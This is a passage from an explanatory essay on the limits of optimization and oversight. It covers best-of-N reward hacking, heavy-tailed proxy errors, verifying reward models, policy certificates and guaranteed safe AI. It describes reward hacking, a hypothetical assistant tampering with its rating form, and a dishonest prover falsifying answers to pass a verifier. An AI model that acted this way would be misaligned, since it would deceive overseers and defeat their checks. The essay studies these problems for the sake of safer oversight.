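This is 0.45 for a single draw, peaks at 0.62 for N = 4, and falls to 0.07 for N = 50. The best N rises to 9 or 10 if only one in 100 outputs is an exploit, and to about 100 if only one in 10,000 is. Making exploits a hundred times rarer therefore allows only about ten times as many draws.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a general condition for the peak. Let r(u) be the true reward of an output that scores higher than a share u of the default outputs. At the best N,

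∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N − 1) du = 0,

which means that a slight increase in N neither raises nor lowers the average true reward. Their method, HedgeTune, solves this equation from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. The overseer therefore has to measure the true reward at least once, perhaps with human experts or a more expensive model.

Khalaf and colleagues also state that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward has at most one peak or trough as N grows. This holds if r(u) itself changes direction at most once, but not in general. Suppose outputs are good if they score between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles or above the 99.999th, and worthless otherwise. A single draw is good 10% of the time, while best-of-50 gives a good output 95% of the time, best-of-5,000 about 6%, and best-of-1,000,000 almost always. A test up to some N therefore doesn't show what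 will happen far beyond it, and a sample of a few thousand outputs contains almost no information about the top millionth.

In one experiment, the language model Pythia 1.4B wrote 60,000 responses to a single prompt. The researchers altered the proxy so that, among the top-scoring responses, a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. They compared best-of-N with soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N outputs at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores. Even when the change affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N earned about 10% more true reward once N reached roughly 50. In a second experiment, the researchers trained small reward models as proxies on preferences from a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Some of these proxies were so poor that the best choice was not to select at all.

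The quality of the reward model matters a good deal. Aminian and colleagues ran the language model Olmo-2 1B on prompts that test for harmful answers and used another language model to judge the answers' true quality. The answers' quality fell at large N when a weak 7-billion-parameter reward model chose them, but not when a stronger 8-billion-parameter one did.

### Robots that pick the best of 75 actions

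Newer evidence comes from robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues studied π0.5, a policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements. At each decision, π0.5 proposed up to 75 short movements, and a physics simulator served as the verifier, choosing among them by predicted progress and safety. The researchers deliberately added errors to the verifier, such as 10 cm of noise in object positions or an arm that responded too strongly to commands. They ran 60 simulated tasks ten times each.

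| Tasks and verifier | N | Safe completions | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60, perfect verifier | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60, flawed verifiers | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Handing over a soda, noisy positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |

Averaged over all tasks, more samples still helped a little, so an overseer who looked only at the average would choose N = 75. That choice apparently did harm on the tasks in the last two rows, but Khattar's team picked those tasks because they show the effect. The human-safety result is a difference of six runs in 50, which could be chance.

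A count of individual decisions gives stronger evidence. The researchers made the verifier reject every movement it predicted to be unsafe, then counted the unsafe movements it still chose. No filter based on the verifier's own predictions can remove these movements, because the verifier wrongly predicted that they were safe. On the same saved decisions, their number rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates.

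Soft selection helped somewhat, but the best setting differed between types of error. With the overly responsive arm, it raised safe completions at N = 75 from 47.8% to 52.2%. Another approach is to keep N fixed and distrust high scores, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does for language models. That paper also cites research in which combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it.

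Some stopping rules for sampling don't account for errors in the proxy. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) presents a method that estimates the upper tail of the reward model's scores and stops when the best score so far exceeds a calculated cap. This saves computation when the scores are accurate. If they aren't, a response that exploits the reward model and gets a very high score would end the search and become the answer.

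### Heavy tails and limits on divergence

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value rises. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains how tails affect what a high proxy score means when the proxy is the true value plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed, a very high score usually combines a fairly high true value with a fairly large error, because an extreme amount of either is so unlikely. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, a very high score almost always comes from an enormous error, and the true value is no better than average.

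El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turn this into a rough limit on selection. If the proxy's correlation with the goal is ρ and the errors have a heavy tail, selecting a smaller top share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This limit is about the top 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed instead, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative down to roughly the top one in 50 billion. An overseer who knows only the correlation therefore can't tell which limit applies.

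Developers often try to contain proxy errors by limiting the KL divergence from a default model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this fails when proxy scores are heavy-tailed. For any target average proxy score and any divergence limit, however small, some policy meets both, and its average true value may be no higher than the default model's.

An example shows how. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t of at least 1. The average error is then 2, and errors above t average 2t. A policy can raise its score by making errors above t slightly more common:

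| t | Default chance of an error above t | New chance | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 20 | 0.08 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 nats |

A policy that exploits larger errors can do so less often, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as the errors grow. If the error is independent of the true value, the rise of 20 brings no real benefit. If the errors were exponentially distributed with mean 1, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 17 nats.

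Capping how much more likely any output can become works better than limiting divergence, although this is an inference from the example. Heavy-tailed errors weaken both limits, but they weaken the cap less. The policies in the table make extreme errors 10,000 and 10 million times as likely. For best-of-16 and a quantilizer with q = 1/16, the cap is 16, so the average error can't exceed the average of the worst sixteenth, which is 8.

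It is unclear whether real reward models have such tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for very high-scoring text. If a model produced the best text from that search 1% of the time, its average score would rise by less than 0.03, and this would take 13 nats. Light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof, and newer reward models may behave differently.

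Light tails are not enough if the error depends on the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives an example in which the error has a heavy tail but tends to be largest when the goal is low. Selecting for a high proxy then drives the goal to its minimum, and a lighter tail makes this happen faster. If the chance of an error above t falls as 1/t³, raising the proxy threshold tenfold eventually cuts the average goal by a factor of about 1,000, compared with about 100 if the chance falls as 1/t². An overseer therefore needs to know how errors relate to the goal as well as how large they get.

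### Whether anyone can locate the breaking point

Maier and colleagues rest their case for a limit on optimizing general-purpose AI partly on results like these. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because the model has limited capacity, the data are finite, and the training algorithm stops short of the optimum.
2. The objective is itself only a proxy, because nobody can write down everything people want.
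3. The tail of the difference between proxy and goal largely determines whether further optimization helps, does nothing or causes harm.
4. Measuring that tail would require a formal statement of the goal, which step 2 rules out. The breaking point is therefore unknown until the system has passed it.
5. For capable agents, passing it could mean an irreversible loss of control, so developers should stop early with a safety margin or restrict the model's capacity.

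Step 4 does not hold in general. The stopping rule from Karwowski's group finds a safe stopping point in advance without a complete statement of the goal, because it needs only a limit on θ. HedgeTune also finds a peak without a formal goal, as long as someone can score a sample of outputs. Step 4 is more convincing when nobody can reliably judge a system's outputs, or when those outputs go far beyond anything in the sample.

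A trustworthy θ is hard to find. Karwowski et al. suggest estimating it from the training data or from expert judgments, but θ depends on every possible action, including those that experts never see. Suppose the assistant could also tamper with the rating form, and that tampering scores 10 on the proxy but has a true value of −1,000. The angle rises from 23° to 114°, and even the first step of training lowers the true reward. An overseer who estimated θ from ordinary replies would still believe that the angle is at most 30°.

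Setting θ, the assumed limit, too high stops training too soon and loses some reward, but setting it too low can be as bad as having no stopping rule. This supports the safety margin in step 5, which can be measured as the number of degrees by which the assumed limit exceeds the best estimate. But no margin below 90° would have covered the rating form case, so the overseer also has to keep such actions out of the system's reach.

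Maier and colleagues also consider harmful over-optimization a plausible default for general-purpose AI, but the evidence for this is weaker. The theorems they cite cover particular families of distributions, the reward models that Kwa's team tested looked mostly light-tailed, and true reward fell in only 19.3% of the reinforcement learning cases. None of these findings comes from a highly capable general-purpose system, so they don't rule out the danger. The case for a limit depends more on how much harm a mistake could do than on how often optimization goes wrong.

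## Bounds for reward models, policies and AI-written proofs

A general-purpose AI system rarely works on a problem as well defined as packing a knapsack. To compute a gap for one of its outputs, an overseer needs three things:

1. A written objective, so that a program can calculate the value of any output.
2. A described set of possible outputs, so that "no output is worth more" has a definite meaning.
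3. A relaxation that a computer can solve, because its optimum is the ceiling.

The knapsack problem has a list of values, a weight limit, and a fractional version that can be solved with one line of arithmetic. A request for a language model's advice on how to tell one's parents about leaving the family business comes without any of these.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models, distinguishes rewards that a program computes, such as whether code passes its tests, from scores given by a learned model. Open-ended helpfulness is mostly scored by a learned model, because nobody can write a formula for good advice.

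The set of outputs is easy to describe if it includes every sequence of up to 200 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only run a network on chosen inputs may have to try every sequence. A solver avoids trying every option in a large knapsack problem by pruning, which relies on the problem's linear structure. The overseer also has no formal way to exclude false or unreadable answers, so the ceiling has to cover those too.

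Without a formula for good advice, the overseer has nothing to relax unless they substitute an objective that a computer can evaluate.

### A ceiling on a reward model's score

The obvious substitute is a reward model, a neural network that developers train on human preferences to score answers. It is only a proxy, but its weights exactly define the score of every possible answer. A certificate could guarantee, for example, that no answer of up to 200 tokens to a given request scores above 12. Nobody seems to have published such a bound for a full-size reward model.

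A valid ceiling is easy to find if it doesn't have to be tight. Many reward models end by rescaling a list of d internal numbers, z₁ to z_d, so that their squares add up to d. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this fact to bound what happens inside small language models. The reward model then multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

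score ≤ √d × √(w₁² + … + w_d²).

Suppose d is 4,096 and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. The ceiling is then about 41 for any possible text. But a text reaches it only if all 4,096 numbers have the same size and each has the same sign as its weight. If the signs were unrelated to the weights, a typical score would be around 0.64 in size. An answer that scored 5 would have a gap of 720%, even if no better answer existed.

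This ceiling is loose because it ignores everything the network does before its last step. A tighter ceiling has to account for which internal numbers the network can produce.

### How verifiers bound a network

Neural-network verifiers do this kind of calculation. They are usually used to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in some region, for example that no slight change to a photograph of a stop sign makes the network misclassify it. The proof is a bound on the network's output over that region.

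Many networks consist of linear steps and ReLUs, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a ReLU's input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. A mixed-integer program can describe its output y exactly, using a variable a that is 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

These constraints force y to equal x if a = 1 and zero if a = 0. The relaxation also allows fractional values of a, so y can exceed its true value.

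For example, take a network with one input x between −2 and 2 and the score

ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 1).

The score is zero up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, and is back to zero at x = 2. Branch and bound proves the maximum in three steps:

1. In the relaxation, the first ReLU can return up to (x + 2)/2, which is 1.5 at x = 1. The ceiling is therefore 1.5, and the best input has a gap of 50%.
2. If x is at most 0, the first ReLU returns exactly 0, and the ceiling for this branch is 0.
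3. If x is at least 0, the first ReLU returns exactly x, and the ceiling for this branch is 1. That is the true maximum.

Some methods also report a gap for the relaxation itself. *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems* (Bunel, Hinder and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that produces both feasible solutions and bounds for the relaxation, so it can prove that a solution is nearly optimal for the relaxation. This gap is different from the one an overseer wants. In the example, a program that solved the relaxation perfectly would report a gap of zero, but its ceiling would still be 1.5.

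Solving a linear program for every branch is too slow for large networks, so most verifiers push ranges of values through the network layer by layer. The simplest version treats each number as independent, which can make the ranges too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. Their sum and their difference each lie between −2 and 2, so adding the two ranges gives −4 to 4. But the sum plus the difference equals twice the first input, so the true range is −2 to 2.

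These errors grow with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used simple ranges for some of the intermediate bounds in a six-layer network, the final bounds changed by more than 700. Better methods track how the numbers depend on one another but need more memory. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so branching can take exponential time.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's yearly competition. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines range propagation with branch and bound and uses mixed-integer programs only for smaller networks. Two researchers had Anthropic's Claude Code write the runner-up, vibecheck, over two months.

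A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. If a tool reports a violation, the organizers check it by running the network on the input the tool gives. They have no equally simple test for a claim that a property holds, and usually discover that such a claim is wrong only if another tool finds a violation.

The table compares the networks in these tests with reward models. The reward model sizes come from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), which examines ten open reward models, and *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that ranks reward models.

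| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Smallest competition network, built to test verifiers | About 100 |
| Two image-recognizing transformers in the competition | 68,000–76,000 |
| Largest competition network, an image classifier | 138 million |
| Vorobyov and Ilyushin's one-hidden-layer test network | 1.1 billion |
| Ten open reward models | 2–27 billion |
| Large reward models on *RewardBench 2* | 70 billion |

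Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the largest competition network still had about 140 million parameters. A 70-billion-parameter reward model is about 500 times as large. It is also a transformer, the design behind most language models, and is closer to a million times as large as the competition's transformers. The competition also includes larger image generators with transformer parts, but only five of their inputs vary.

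Model size is one obstacle, and the set of inputs a bound must cover is another. The test for the two small transformers allows each color value in an image to change by at most 1/255 of its range. A ceiling for a reward model would have to cover every possible answer, which is a much larger region, and range propagation gets looser as the region grows. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* extends its certificates to models about the size of GPT-2 (2019), but only for small neighborhoods around particular inputs. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies parts of a small language model and explicitly makes no formal guarantee for all inputs.

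An overseer could use a smaller reward model, which would be easier to bound, but smaller reward models may also be the ones that most need a limit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a language model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score mainly by writing longer answers, while response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

### Certificates for a policy

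Reinforcement learning already has a gap of its own. Its objective is the average total reward, and in small environments a program can bound the best reward any policy could earn. Dann, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Certificates*, proposed that a learning algorithm should announce, before each episode (one run of the task), how far its current policy might fall short of the best one. The certificate is

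upper limit on the best policy's reward − lower limit on the current policy's reward.

The upper limit acts as the dual bound. The algorithm also has to estimate the current policy's reward, whereas a solver can calculate its incumbent's value. Both limits come from data, so they hold with high probability rather than certainty.

Suppose a program chooses between two treatments. Treatment A has helped 700 of 1,000 patients, and treatment B has helped 65 of 100. A standard inequality gives limits that all hold with at least 95% confidence.

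| Treatment | Observed success | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 65.3% | 74.7% |
| B | 65% | 50.2% | 79.8% |

Dann's algorithms always choose the option with the highest upper limit, because it might be the best and trying it provides useful data. Here they choose B, with a certificate of 79.8 − 50.2 = 29.6 percentage points. A doctor who finds that too risky can prescribe A instead, which is at most 14.5 points worse than the best treatment.

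Dann and colleagues also ran a simulation with 10 states, 40 actions and five decisions per episode. After two million episodes, they changed the kinds of cases the algorithm faced. The policy's true shortfall, which the algorithm can't observe, jumped, and so did the certificate. The two had a correlation of 0.94.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests using such certificates to decide when a policy is good enough to deploy. An overseer who distrusts the reward could instead treat a certificate near zero as a warning.

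Collecting enough data is difficult. For an environment of the simulation's size, but without changing cases, Dann's formula allows about six million episodes with certificates above 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. This number grows with the square of the number of states, so if every possible conversation is a separate state, no language model could collect enough data.

### Exploitability

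In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy has no fixed value because the result depends on the opponent. Researchers therefore measure how much each player could win by responding perfectly to the other's strategy, and call the sum of the two amounts the exploitability of the pair of strategies. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) notes that exploitability is never negative and is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy.

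Suppose a win in rock–paper–scissors is worth 1 point and a loss is worth −1. Player 1 plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Player 2 plays all three equally often.

- Player 2's best response to Player 1 is always to play paper, which beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time. It earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round.
- Player 1 can't earn more than 0 against Player 2, whatever they play.

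The exploitability is therefore 0.25, which is also the distance between two bounds. Player 1's strategy guarantees Player 1 an average of at least −0.25, and Player 2's strategy limits Player 1 to an average of at most 0. The value of the game under perfect play lies between these bounds, just as a solver's optimum lies between the incumbent and the ceiling.

Calculating a perfect response usually requires knowing the whole game. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) avoids this by replacing unexplored parts of the game with upper and lower bounds on what the players could earn there. A checker can then confirm the exploitability in time proportional to the size of the explored part. In simple games where players alternate and see everything, the explored part needs to include only about √N of the N possible endings.

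Some games have no short certificate. Zhang and Sandholm describe repeated matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. After each round, only Player 2 learns what the opponent played. A twenty-round game has about a trillion possible endings, and as the required accuracy increases, a certificate has to cover nearly the whole game.

For agents in larger games, researchers can train an opponent to look for weaknesses. As with the search for a better packing, finding one proves that the agent falls short of optimal play, but a failed search does little to prove that the agent has none.

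### Confidence in place of proof

When a proven bound is too loose to be useful, statistics can tighten it. *Tightening optimality gap with confidence through conformal prediction* (Li, Klamkin and colleagues, 2025, for ICLR 2026) does this for power grids. The problem is to choose how much each power station generates so as to minimize total cost. The cost of any feasible plan is therefore at or above the optimum, and the proven bound is at or below it.

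Li's group had one learned model produce feasible plans and another produce valid lower bounds, which gave an interval certain to contain the optimum. They then narrowed it as follows:

1. Take many earlier cases with known optima and measure how far the optimum usually lies from each end of the interval.
2. Move both ends inward by amounts based on these distances.
3. Adjust the result on a separate set of solved cases until it contains the optimum in about 90% of them.
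4. Cut off anything outside the proven interval, which can't exclude the optimum.
5. Leave an interval alone if it was already very narrow.

The table gives the average width of the intervals as a percentage of the optimal cost.

| Grid | Proven interval | 90% interval | Test cases where the 90% interval held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 nodes | 0.410% | 0.187% | 90.3% |
| 118 nodes | 0.281% | 0.103% | 90.0% |
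| 1,354 nodes | 3.949% | 1.037% | 89.7% |

The widths for the largest grid varied a lot between random splits of the data. *Learning-Based Hierarchical Approach for Fast Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) also obtained much tighter bounds than the relaxation did on knapsack, facility location and vehicle routing problems.

A 90% interval misses the optimum about one time in ten, and an overseer can't tell from the interval when this has happened. The percentage is only an average over many cases, as with Clarke and Stellato's stopping rule, which also uses conformal prediction. Without step 5, the intervals contained the optimum only about half the time in the 5% of test cases with the tightest proven bounds. An overseer who investigates the outputs that appear closest to the optimum would be looking at much the same group.

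The guarantee also weakens if new cases differ from the old ones, and an AI system could cause this by influencing which problems it receives or how people write them down. A proof covers one particular case, so it stays valid no matter who chose that case.

For large reward models, there are no cases with known optima to learn from, because nobody knows the highest score any answer can get. The best score found so far is a poor substitute, because the interval would then predict what past searches found rather than the highest possible score.

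### A gap that AI closed from both sides

AI systems can also write the bounds themselves. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n³ arithmetic operations with the method taught in school. Researchers compare methods by this exponent, and lower is better. The key to lowering it has been to reduce the number of multiplications, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024). The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

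In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method for matrix multiplication with an exponent of 9/4. On November 24 it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The gap in this table is the difference between the two exponents divided by the best method's exponent.

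| Time | Best method | Proven lower limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2026 | About 2.37 | 2 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 2 | 11% |
| November 2026 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0% |

Less than a third of the fall in the gap came from the new method, and the rest came from the new lower limit. In October, an observer who knew only the old limit of 2 would have calculated a gap of 11% for a method that was already optimal.

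Other people can check both the faster method and the lower bound. Outside researchers have given another proof for the method, and the exponent in the bound has been formalized in Lean. From the result, OpenAI also knows that searching for a lower exponent is pointless, although a method with the same exponent could still be faster in practice.

The problem meets the first two requirements, since the exponent is a precise objective and the possible outputs are all the methods built from basic arithmetic. But no standard relaxation gave a good bound, so the model had to find a new mathematical argument. For other well-defined problems with loose bounds, an overseer could ask an AI system for a tighter bound and check the proof. This doesn't help with the advice about the family business, where there is no precise statement to prove.

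### Interactive proofs with human judgment

If only people can judge an output, the objective might consist of their answers to many questions. Checking a claim about it would normally mean asking every question again. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover answers a weaker verifier's questions until the verifier is convinced, and a false claim almost certainly fails. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, ICML 2026) extends interactive proofs to computations that consult an oracle, a black box such as a human expert or a database.

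Earlier work on this problem used debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. Debate needs two equally capable systems, at least one of them truthful. Chen's group needs only one system, which may be dishonest. In outline, their basic method has three steps:

1. The prover runs the computation and commits to a list of every question it put to the oracle and every answer.
2. It proves that these answers lead to the claimed result.
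3. The verifier puts a small sample of the questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

The main objection is a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation with an oracle. If a single oracle answer can change the result, the verifier may have to check every answer.

Chen and colleagues reply that many useful computations are robust, meaning that the result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers change. To change a robust result, the prover has to falsify more than that fraction, and checking a random sample will probably catch it. If the fraction is 5%, 90 random checks will miss every false answer less than 1% of the time, whether there are 1,000 answers or a million. They also have a method that needs only one question, but it requires the oracle to be a simple kind of polynomial, and there is no evidence that human judgment is one.

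Robustness is a reasonable assumption for something like an average rating. It is less convincing for the example Chen's group gives, a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. The group suggests making computations robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, one of them unacceptable, and ten people judge each clause. A dishonest prover would have to falsify only six of the 10,000 answers to get the contract approved. The verifier would need about 1,700 questions to have a good chance of catching this, more than the 1,000 needed to ask one person about every clause.

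Interactive proofs could therefore help with the first requirement by allowing an objective that includes human judgments. They can show that a computation ran correctly, but someone still has to find a computation that proves an upper bound on the score of any output.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious research program, guaranteed safe AI, would bound harm instead of the objective. A verifier checks a system's outputs before they affect the world, using a world model, which describes what each output might lead to, and a safety specification, which describes what must not happen. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense by proponents, gives the example of a proof that there is at most a 1% chance of some component getting hotter than 15°C. If we had such a bound for every serious harm, how hard the system had optimized would matter much less.

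Critics object that the guarantee applies only to a model of the world, not to the world itself. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers could verify that its software was free of certain errors, but nobody could prove that it would land safely. Similarly, a verifier using Dantzig's food data would have confirmed that 500 gallons of vinegar were filling.

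The proponents agree that every model is imperfect but argue that an imperfect model can still be sound. A model is sound if everything it implies is true, even if vague. For example, it may give an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the exact figure. The proponents would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simpler backup if the data stop matching the model.

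A vague model works like a relaxation. It allows everything that can happen and also some things that can't, so its ceiling on harm is valid but may be too high to be useful. A verifier with a very cautious model would reject many safe outputs. Somebody also has to establish that the model is sound, and for physical systems that takes measurement as well as proof. The proponents mention a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in a simulation with three extra springs that represented the soft rubber of the bat. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody has proved a limit on the simulation's error.

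The backup makes the problem easier because the verifier has to prove only that the next few steps leave the backup able to recover, not that the main system will stay safe for hours. This suits a machine that can slow down or stop, but it helps less with a language model, since nobody can take back a persuasive message once a person has read it.
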